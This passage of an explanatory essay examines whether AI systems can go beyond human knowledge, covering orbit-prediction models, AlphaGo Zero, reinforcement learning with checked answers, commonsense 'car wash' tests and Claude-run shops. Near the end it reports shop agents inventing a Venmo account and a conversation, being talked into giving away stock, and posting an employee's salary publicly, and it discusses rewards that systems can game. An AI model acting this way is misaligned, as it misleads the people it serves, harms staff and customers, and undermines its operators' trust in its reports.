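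Brahe's journal also shows an ambiguity in the first step of the case for permanent checking. People wrote the journal, but what they wrote depended on where the planets were. Text that reports measurements gives a model some access to the world beyond its authors' opinions, so the theorem's third assumption may not hold for such text. Where nobody measured anything, the text contains only what people thought, and this argument gives no reason to expect more from it.

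### A model trained on orbits

A model rewarded for accurate predictions might learn a law of nature, or it might only learn to predict well. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with a model similar to the imagined Brahe model. They used Newton's laws to simulate solar systems with one to ten planets and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They then trained a model with 109 million weights on 10 million of these records, about 20 billion tokens, to predict the next position.

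The model predicted very well on solar systems it had not seen, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect match. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position.

The researchers then tested whether the model had learned anything like Newton's law, under which the force between a star of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at distance r is proportional to m₁m₂/r². They trained the model further to output the force, giving it the true value at 1% of the points in the orbits of our own solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. On a larger set of simulated systems, they used a program to search for the formula that best fit the model's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)),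 which doesn't depend on distance. In another, it was proportional to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

As a control, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies from the two most similar known cases. The same search then recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

The control had an advantage because the recorded orbits contained very little information about the planet's mass, m₂, which hardly affects its path around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by revealing the force at two points in each test system. They also ran a version in which the two bodies had similar masses, and the formula was still wrong (m₁/eʳ). Missing information about mass therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole failure.

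They found a similar pattern in Othello, a board game. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal ones. When the researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, their reconstructions often contained errors, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The models seemed to have learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict moves.

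Vafa and colleagues also gave a smaller test to three leading language models of mid-2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the full path of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor, although the training data of all three models certainly included Newton's law. Recognising an unlabelled case of the law is harder than reciting the formula, and people mean this kind of gap when they say that a model lacks real-world sense.

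Yudkowsky and Soares cite studies of this kind in a note on the If Anyone Builds It page to show where language models still fell short. The result doesn't refute their claim about what is possible in principle, and Vafa doesn't say it does. In MIT's article on the study, *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, he explains that the team asked only whether models had so far made the leap from prediction to understanding.

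### Two replies to the orbit experiment

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. The model began training with no information about which bins were close together in space, and it never learned this properly. Without an accurate representation of space, a model cannot accurately calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

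Liu and colleagues gave their own models ordinary numbers and added some noise during training so that the models learned to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions a model could use. With 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the forces less precisely (about 0.9). With only two positions, it encoded the forces almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. In Newton's physics, the current position and the one before it are enough to determine the next.

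This supports the Brahe argument in its literal form, because a model that only had to predict positions arrived at the geometry that Kepler found and Brahe did not. But the model that could see further back also predicted more accurately, so rewarding accurate prediction favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces. The model learned the forces once researchers who already knew Newton's law restricted what it could see.

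Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the test itself was at fault, because the extra training Vafa and colleagues used to probe the model's grasp of forces overwrote what it had learned. Internò's team left the trained model unchanged and fitted a simple linear formula to its internal activity. On systems outside the range of the training data, the formula recovered the inverse-square pattern with a correlation above 0.90, while the extra training could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. When they repeated the orbit experiment, the extra training led the model to discard speed and distance, which change along an orbit, and to rely on constants such as mass.

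Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that a quantity can be present in a model's internal activity without the model using it, which is a reason not to rely on such readings. The two findings are compatible, because the orbit model may well have contained the makings of Newton's law and still failed to use them after being adapted to a new task in a standard way. That failure matters more to someone who needs a sensible answer to a new problem.

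A model can also analyse data as a scientist does, without further training. Panchekha's undated blog post *Can LLMs accelerate science?* describes giving ChatGPT Pro about 15,000 simulated observations of a sun, a Mars-like planet and a pole star. He removed the labels and told it that the numbers came from a "nanocircuit" experiment. After 67 minutes, ChatGPT had considered a model that amounts to Mars orbiting the sun in circles, but it never reached ellipses. When he told it the answer, it worked for another 41 minutes and largely agreed. This was one informal run. Unlike Kepler, ChatGPT did not know that the data described planets, and Panchekha suspects that hiding the spherical nature of the measurements made the task too hard.

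In all these tests, somebody already knew the right law and could check the model's work against it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires researchers to know in advance what to look for. When the law is unknown, accurate predictions may not be enough to identify it. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives the example of an object moving in a perfect circle. Two different laws of force can produce the same motion because the object's distance from the centre never changes, so the record doesn't show how the force varies with distance. Recording the same circle again doesn't help. Releasing the object and watching how it moves can distinguish the laws, and an instrument can record the result.

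## AlphaGo Zero and learning from results instead of human examples

A program can also learn from the results of its own actions, without any human examples. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built in 2017 to play Go, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more of the board. DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo, first learned from human games, but AlphaGo Zero used none. Both programs are now dated and could only play Go, but comparing them helps show the benefits and drawbacks of learning from human examples.

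AlphaGo started from human games but also learned from results. It had two networks. One learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by reinforcement learning. The other learned to estimate who would win from a given position, using games that the first network had played against itself. During a match, a search looked ahead, using the first network to suggest moves and the second to evaluate the resulting positions. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

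### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a training loop that begins with random play:

1. A single network starts with random weights. For any position, it gives a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v, where −1 is a loss and +1 a win.
2. Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It spends more of them on moves that the network favours or that have led to good positions. The number of simulations each move receives determines a new set of probabilities, π.
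3. The program chooses moves from π for both sides until the game ends. A scoring rule then sets the result, z, at +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
5. The new network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next games.

Step 4 reduces the quantity

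(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²,

where θ stands for the weights. The first term is the error in the forecast. If the network gives a position 0.8 and then loses, this term is 3.24, but if it wins, the term is only 0.04. The second term is large when the network gives a low probability to moves that the search preferred, and the third keeps the weights small. The loop works because the search looks further ahead than the network does, so π is usually better than p. Copying π improves the network, and a better network improves the next search.

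The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it won a match against that version by 100 games to 0. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, using much the same method as AlphaGo Zero but starting from human games.

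The score of 100–0 exaggerates the benefit of leaving out human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Two changes to the network's design added about 600 rating points each, and a 200-point lead is enough to win about 75% of games. For a fairer comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict expert human moves. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours.

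AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later played previously unknown variations more often than the standard ones. It differed from human players both in style and in the order it learned things. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things people learn.

During AlphaGo Zero's training, the rules and the final score were the only checks on its moves, and no person judged them. People supplied the rules, the shape of the board and its symmetries. The researchers used a stricter version of Go scoring that a program can apply by itself, because ordinary scoring is not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries. To save time, the program resigned games that looked hopeless. It tested this shortcut by playing a tenth of its games to the end, to keep the share of wrongly resigned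 games below 5%.

The ceiling claim concerns systems that learn only from human output, so this result does not refute it, but it does show that a developer can avoid that condition. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". They hoped to apply it to other structured problems, such as protein folding and the search for new materials. But Go is unusually well suited to this method, because a game played inside a computer is a real game of Go and its result is never in doubt.

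### Move 37 and the limits of human judgement

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play so early. Commentators first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's network had estimated about a one in 10,000 chance that a human would choose the move. AlphaGo won the game, and the move became famous for its originality.

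Silver and Sutton use the term "human prejudgement" for rewards that depend on what an expert thinks of an action before seeing its consequences. They argue that such rewards usually create an "impenetrable ceiling", because a system cannot discover better strategies that its raters undervalue. If the commentators had scored AlphaGo's moves during training, their scores would have made moves like the 37th less likely. A single win is weak evidence that any one move was good, but a system that learns from results compares moves across a great many games.

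The same problem affects checking after training. A reviewer with a veto might have blocked move 37 and made AlphaGo weaker, but might also have helped in the fourth game, which AlphaGo lost. The value of a human check depends on whether the reviewer can tell a good unfamiliar move from a bad one, which becomes harder as the system's ability exceeds the reviewer's.

Silver and Sutton expect this problem to spread well beyond games. They think human data is nearing its limit in mathematics, coding and science, because developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the material that could still improve a strong system. That material also doesn't contain theorems and technologies that no one has discovered yet. They want rewards to come from the environment instead, through signals such as error rates, exam results or energy use. One of their examples, AlphaProof, started from about 100,000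 human proofs and generated 100 million more while working with a proof checker.

They suggest that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by testing it against the world. They argue that a system that never runs such tests will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

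This is a good argument about beliefs that nearly everybody shares. The claim that useful data is running out is less well supported, since the essay gives no estimate of how much remains. Silver and Sutton also go too far when they say that systems built around human data cannot exceed existing human knowledge, since a model can combine facts that no single person knew all of.

Their proposal keeps people in the process. They give the example of an assistant that suggests cake recipes. An expert who reads a recipe and predicts that the cake will be good is prejudging it, while somebody who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty is supplying a result. This check depends on the person eating, but that person only reports how the cake tasted and does not need to know how to bake.

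### How a language model learns from a known answer

For a language model, a stored answer can serve the same purpose as the final score in Go. One question from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students, describes a town of 900 residents, of whom 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a garden spade and all 900 own a bag of candy hearts. Among them, 437 own exactly two of these items and 234 own exactly three. The question asks how many residents own all four, and the answer is 73.

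Suppose that a model writes eight solutions and two of them end in 73. A program gives those two a reward of 1 and the others 0. GRPO, a widely used training method, then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens in correct attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable.

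To see the effect on the answer, treat each solution as a single choice with a 25% chance of being right. The average push on the logarithm of the odds is

(2 × 1.73 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.58 × 0.25) / 8 ≈ 0.43.

The factors 0.75 and 0.25 measure how strongly the log-probability of a right or a wrong answer responds to a change in those odds. With a step size of 1, the odds of a right answer rise from 0.33 to 0.51, and its probability rises from 25% to 34%. Real training usually takes much smaller steps and repeats them over thousands of questions.

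Nobody has to read the solutions, but the reward doesn't depend on how the model reached 73. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a solution to this question that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, wrote before any such training. The model first got a negative number of residents, wrote that this was impossible and tried again. In its final attempt, it added the four groups of owners to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then used 805 instead of 905 for 437 + 2 × 234. The two errors cancelled, so the model still answered 73.

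A program that compares final answers would give this solution full marks, and training would reinforce the errors along with the rest of the solution. Yue and colleagues had picked the solution by hand as an example of correct reasoning, so human readers seem to have missed the errors too. Checking the solution with a calculator would have revealed both errors. Training on programming tasks has a similar weakness, since faulty code can pass a faulty test and be rewarded.

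With this method, a model also learns nothing from a question that is far too hard for it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. A model that solves a question 1% of the time has only about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, so it often learns nothing from the questions that could improve it most.

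### Whether the training adds ability or reliability

Yue and colleagues asked whether this kind of training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it succeed more often on problems it could already solve. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that added new abilities should therefore raise pass@256 as well as pass@1.

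For Qwen2.5-7B, pass@1 rose a great deal and pass@256 did not. The researchers trained it on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested it on other problems from the collection and on MATH500, an easier set:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
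| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. The original model could solve 23 of the 30 questions in the 2024 AIME given enough attempts, and a version trained with reinforcement learning could solve 19, all of which were among the 23. On a set of programming problems, where lucky guesses are very unlikely, another model solved 23 before this training and 20 after it, including only one it had not solved before.

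Yue and colleagues attribute the contrast with AlphaGo Zero to the larger number of possible actions in language. Random moves in Go still lead to a finished game with a winner, but random tokens will practically never form a correct proof or a working program, so a language model has to start from what it learned from human text. This makes success possible, but it also keeps most attempts close to what the model already tends to write. Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's solutions did expand the set of problems a model could solve.

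Other researchers disagree about how general the result is. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training expanded what models could solve, and other work that finds real gains when the reasoning is scored as well as the answer. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems during training. Some problems that the model could not solve in 256 attempts became solvable, while others stopped being solvable, so the total can stay flat or fall even when the model solves new problems. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A model that fails eight times may still succeed on a later attempt, which gives the training something to reinforce.

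Cai and colleagues tried to supply the missing successes. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave it a teacher model's worked solutions to a few of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but it is poor evidence that learning from results alone can do so, because the teacher provided the first examples of success.

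A larger comparison supports Yue's side. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026), an independent researcher, compared 20 released models with the versions their developers had used as starting points for reinforcement learning. These starting models already wrote out long chains of reasoning. Yang split each improvement into three parts: finishing more answers within the token limit, getting more of the finished answers right, and solving problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts. When the limit was tight, most of the improvement came from finishing more answers. On one group of problems, the starting models scored 44% and the trained models 68% with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, but the starting models reached 80% with a limit of 64,000.

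The trained models became more reliable where the starting models already had enough room, and their accuracy on finished physics problems rose in all 16 such cases. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up on further sampling or reading. Eight failed attempts is a low bar for calling a problem unsolved, but a stricter one would tend to reduce the number of new solutions further.

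*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining models' internal representations. It reports that this training changes which outputs a model favours but not how it internally represents errors in arithmetic reasoning. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, takes the middle position that training mostly makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already do, but may produce new abilities at the edge of its competence.

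The evidence suggests that the main effect was greater reliability in the models these researchers could examine. Those models were small, with at most 32 billion weights. Leading companies train larger models for much longer, and the results cannot settle whether the main effect is the same in those.

Even if the effect is only greater reliability, that does little to support the ceiling claim. Yue's limit is what the starting model can produce in hundreds of attempts, which isn't tied to what people can do. The chess models were already evidence that choosing more consistently among familiar moves can be enough to beat every player they learned from. The dispute does affect how far such a system can go beyond its starting point without new help.

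Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B solved 10.2% of the Omni-MATH test problems in one attempt and 69.1% within 256 attempts. The higher figure is useful only if there is a way to pick out the correct attempt. A program can quickly run 256 pieces of code against a reliable test, whereas a person would have to read all of them.

### Results from outside a computer

Silver and Sutton expect AI systems to run experiments themselves, for example by controlling a robotic arm in a laboratory or operating a telescope remotely. A model would propose an experiment, receive a measurement from an instrument, and use it to choose the next experiment. These measurements could contradict a belief that every scientist in the field held.

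Such experiments would be much slower than Go. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second during its first three days of training. If each game had been a day-long laboratory test, 4.9 million of them would have taken more than 13,000 years one after another, or about 13 years with 1,000 running at once. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this general problem, noting that a new drug still needs trials that nobody can complete overnight. A system that learns from physical experiments must therefore learn much more from each result than AlphaGo Zero did.

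Simulation is faster, but it brings back some of the human limits. In one of their examples, a system looks for a stronger material and receives its reward from a materials simulator. People write such simulators from the physics they know, so a system can learn to exploit a mistake in the program. A person or machine still has to make the material and test its strength by pulling it until it breaks.

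Choosing what to measure is also harder than in Go, where winning is the whole aim. Silver and Sutton imagine a health assistant whose reward combines resting heart rate, sleep and daily steps. A drug that slows the heart would improve the heart rate measurement without making the user fitter. They suggest that users report how satisfied they are, so that the system can adjust how it combines the measurements. A small amount of human feedback would then guide a large amount of automatic learning. But a user who is pleased with a fitness plan after a week doesn't yet know its effects over ten years, so this feedback can also be prejudgement.

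For some decisions, the result that matters never happens. An employer who turns down an applicant does not find out how well that person would have done the job. A doctor who gives one treatment cannot observe how the same patient would have responded to another. Trials on many people can estimate the average difference between options, but they are expensive, and nobody runs them for most everyday decisions. Without a measurement to learn from, developers have to rely on people's opinions about what makes a good decision.

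## Everyday practical sense: the car wash question and a shop run by a language model

Everyday advice is hard for a program to score, and chatbots can get it badly wrong. In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking, even though he needed to take the car with him.

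A few days later Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one service, put the question to 53 models without any other instructions. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 11 models chose "drive" on a single run. When Opper ran every model ten more times, only five were right each time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 was right seven times, and 33 models were never right.

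Ten runs is a small sample. A model that gets the question right a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row, so a few of the 33 could probably answer correctly sometimes. Opper also had an interest in the result, since it sells tools for giving models more context, the remedy Wunderlich recommends. But the company published its data, and the test is easy to repeat.

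Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback, gave 10,000 people the same choice for Opper, and 71.5% chose "drive". More than a quarter chose "walk", the same mistake the models made, although they had only two buttons and little time to think. A hurried reviewer could easily approve the advice to walk, but anyone who followed it would notice the mistake on arrival.

### A familiar pattern or an unclear question

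Nearly all the wrong answers gave the same reasons: 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. This suggests that a pattern common in written advice outweighed an unstated requirement. Commenters on the forum Hacker News linked the failure to the frame problem, the long-standing difficulty in AI of working out which unstated facts matter.

But a correct answer doesn't prove that a model took the car into account. In Opper's first run, Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten repeats, it gave the same argument but chose "walk" every time. Another model might choose "drive" only because it tends to favour driving.

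Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separated these cases by changing one fact in each question. Somebody who wants to buy a gift card at the car wash doesn't need the car, so a model that has taken the car into account should switch from "drive" to "walk". Write p₁ for the probability that a model chooses the more demanding option when the hidden requirement applies, and p₀ for the probability that it does so when the requirement doesn't apply. The researchers' measure is

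S = p₁ − p₀.

A perfect model scores 1. A model that always chooses to drive gets the car wash question right every time and scores 0.

They first examined seven open models whose probabilities they could read directly. For each one, they calculated log p(walk) − log p(drive) while varying the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, then did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. If the need for the car decided the answer, this score would stay below zero at every distance. Instead, it fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount. Six of the models switched from walking to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

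The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving to the car wash at every distance, but it only weakly favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away. Its score for that coffee trip was +0.9, which gives walking about a 71% share of the probability. The car wash lowered the score by about 2.5, reducing walking's share to about 17%. The model was right because its preference for walking was already weak, and distance still influenced it as it did the others. In Opper's test, which used slightly different wording and a different way of reading the answer, the same model was right in only one of ten runs.

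For their main test, Li and colleagues used 100 pairs of everyday questions that differed by a word or two. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can easily carry. They kept a pair only if at least four of five human raters agreed on each answer. The scores below are for models as they stood in July 2026:

| | Chose the demanding option when necessary | Chose it when unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
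| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

All ten models in the test applied a nonexistent requirement more often than they missed a real one. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.876 on S, slightly above the raters' 0.867, even though the raters had the advantage that their own answers determined which questions stayed in the test.

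The models still did worst on questions where, as with the car wash, an object has to be at the destination. They recognised the requirement 73% of the time on these questions, compared with 92% to 100% on other types. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose to drive only 46% of the time.

Some people blame the question instead. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at the company, who sees such puzzles as tests of whether a model can work out what a user intends. The article argues that a deliberately unclear question will naturally get odd answers. Opper's forced-choice format also prevented the models from asking what the user meant.

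Ambiguity may explain some errors. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, which would make sense if the car were already there. But most wrong answers were about fuel and distance, and the models also did badly on the tyre question, even though human raters had agreed on its answer.

*Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026) reports errors that ambiguity can't explain. Its basic puzzle gives the number of Alice's brothers and sisters and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is Alice's sisters plus Alice herself. Changing the numbers leaves the puzzle equally clear and easy, yet models' accuracy rose and fell sharply between versions. Control questions ruled out simple trouble reading the words or numbers. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini did better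 but were still erratic. Both date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

### Knowing a fact and using it

A model can know the relevant fact and still give the wrong advice. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) gave 12 models 1,145 impossible requests, such as planning how to carry water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded each request with distracting numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, pointing out the problem and refusing to produce a plan in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, and eight of the 12 models were below 30%. The researchers deliberately kept questions that made a model fail, so these figures don't estimate how often such errors happen in ordinary use.

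Models often mentioned the obstacle but produced the plan anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did this on 44% of the questions. When the researchers asked only about the underlying fact, without the task, models that had gone along with an impossible request could often state why it was impossible.

Better instructions have had mixed results. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, a March 2026 follow-up, reports that a short prompt that made Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason in a set order produced the right answer to the car wash question in all 100 trials. Placing the same prompt inside longer instructions of the kind companies use cut the success rate to between 0% and 30%. Wu and colleagues also report large gains from prompting. But Li and colleagues, who checked whether the answer changed when the requirement was removed, found a reliable improvement in only one of 12 planned combinations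 of prompt and model, and it raised S by just 0.04. Another prompt made DeepSeek R1 choose the demanding option 31 percentage points more often when there was no need for it.

The original question is no longer a good test because, Danilevsky says, models have since learned it from the web. By June 2026, several models on Opper's page of collected answers recommended taking the car, and one answer cited the viral test itself as evidence. The July result for tyres suggests that the models had learned the famous example better than the principle behind it. Neither July study included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which are newer and may do better.

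### The octopus and the four-year-old

These errors might seem to confirm an older argument that text alone can't teach a system about the world. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people on separate desert islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies so well that it can impersonate one of the people. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to defend herself with sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can only send words that resemble earlier replies. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which for them depends on what speakers intend to convey about something outside language.

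Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has estimated in talks that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about two megabytes a second through the optic nerves. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. A child sees how things fall, spill and break, which people seldom write down because everyone knows it. LeCun therefore wants systems that learn from video and their own actions, and that predict the consequences of an action before taking it. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a 2025 model built on these ideas, learned from more than a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings, and could then plan how a robot arm should move objects in laboratories that were new to it.

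The best reply to Bender and Koller is that their octopus overheard very little. Language models learn from repair manuals, accident reports and accounts of bear attacks, whose contents depend on what happened to the writers, much as Brahe's journal depended on where the planets were. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2 and got useless replies. Later chatbots can give ordinary safety advice because many people have written it down. Wu and colleagues' findings strengthen this reply, since a model that can explain why a slotted spoon won't hold water has already learned the fact it failed to use. Further training on suitable tasks might teach it to use such facts. The reply is weaker for skills people can't put into words, such as sensing that a stack of boxes is about to topple.

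Current systems also learn from more than text. *Modele językowe dostały do prowadzenia prawdziwy samochód* (Kowal, 2026) describes DrivingBench, an experiment in which four general-purpose models steered a Toyota Corolla around an empty car park using images from its cameras. GPT-6 Astra finished the 130-metre course on its second attempt, but Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. One short drive is weak evidence of practical sense, but the octopus could not have attempted it.

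Even if LeCun is right about language models, his argument gives little support to the claim that people will always need to check AI output. He proposes a different kind of machine that would learn directly from the world.

### A small shop in an office

The car wash question tests a single decision, while running a business requires many connected ones. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems for safety, let a model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office as an experiment called Project Vend. The first phase ran from 13 March to 17 April, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026).

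The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. Claude Sonnet 3.7 decided what to stock and when to reorder, set the prices, and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Under its instructions, which Willison reproduces in part in *Project Vend*, it had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. People placed the orders and filled the shelves, and Andon Labs played the part of the wholesaler without telling the model.

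The shop lost money, nearly 20% of its value according to *Here’s What Happened when AI Was Put in Charge*, a summary by the news aggregator Ground News and a weak source. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, Claude bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost. For a while it told customers to pay into a nonexistent Venmo account. It also described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

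Customers noticed many of the errors, but they had no power to correct them, and telling Claude often made no difference. One customer pointed out that Claude was charging $3 for Coke Zero beside a fridge where staff could take it for free, and Claude did not change the price. Another asked why it gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount when nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. Claude praised the point and announced it would end discount codes, but started offering them again within days.

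Vedomosti notes that the inventory system didn't show Claude what each item had cost. With those figures, a simple program could have prevented the sales below cost.

### Better tools and the same eagerness to please

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the second phase, says the shop had largely stopped having loss-making weeks and had opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic had switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and given them better tools. Claude could now see what it had paid for its stock, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also made it research a new product's price and delivery time before replying to a request, and counts this among the most effective changes. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from better models, because the models and the tools changed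 together.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the new agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same underlying model and so sharing many blind spots. The company suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive.

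People still caught serious mistakes. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price set in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Many human shopkeepers would have missed that law too. When somebody reported shoplifting, Claude tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour. Another employee pointed out that Claude had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was below California's legal minimum. Claude could have looked up both rules on the web, but no procedure required it to.

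The agent remained easy to manipulate. When Anthropic let journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* test it, they persuaded it to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and its entire stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

### A shop with a street door

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a full-sized shop in San Francisco run by a Claude-based agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company gave Luna $100,000, a credit card and two human employees, and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. By mid-September the shop had taken in about $20,000 and had a little over $60,000 left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026).

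That loss is weak evidence about the agent's judgement. Five months' rent was $37,500, which would explain almost all of the fall in the balance if the shop paid it from the same budget. New shops often lose money, and nobody ran a matching shop under a human manager.

The model's individual decisions are more informative. It charged $48 for a book regularly priced at $25. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that it approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. It posted an employee's salary in a public channel. It also offered another employee an advance through Venmo, although it had no Venmo account. More than a year earlier, the AI running the office shop had directed customers to a Venmo account that didn't exist.

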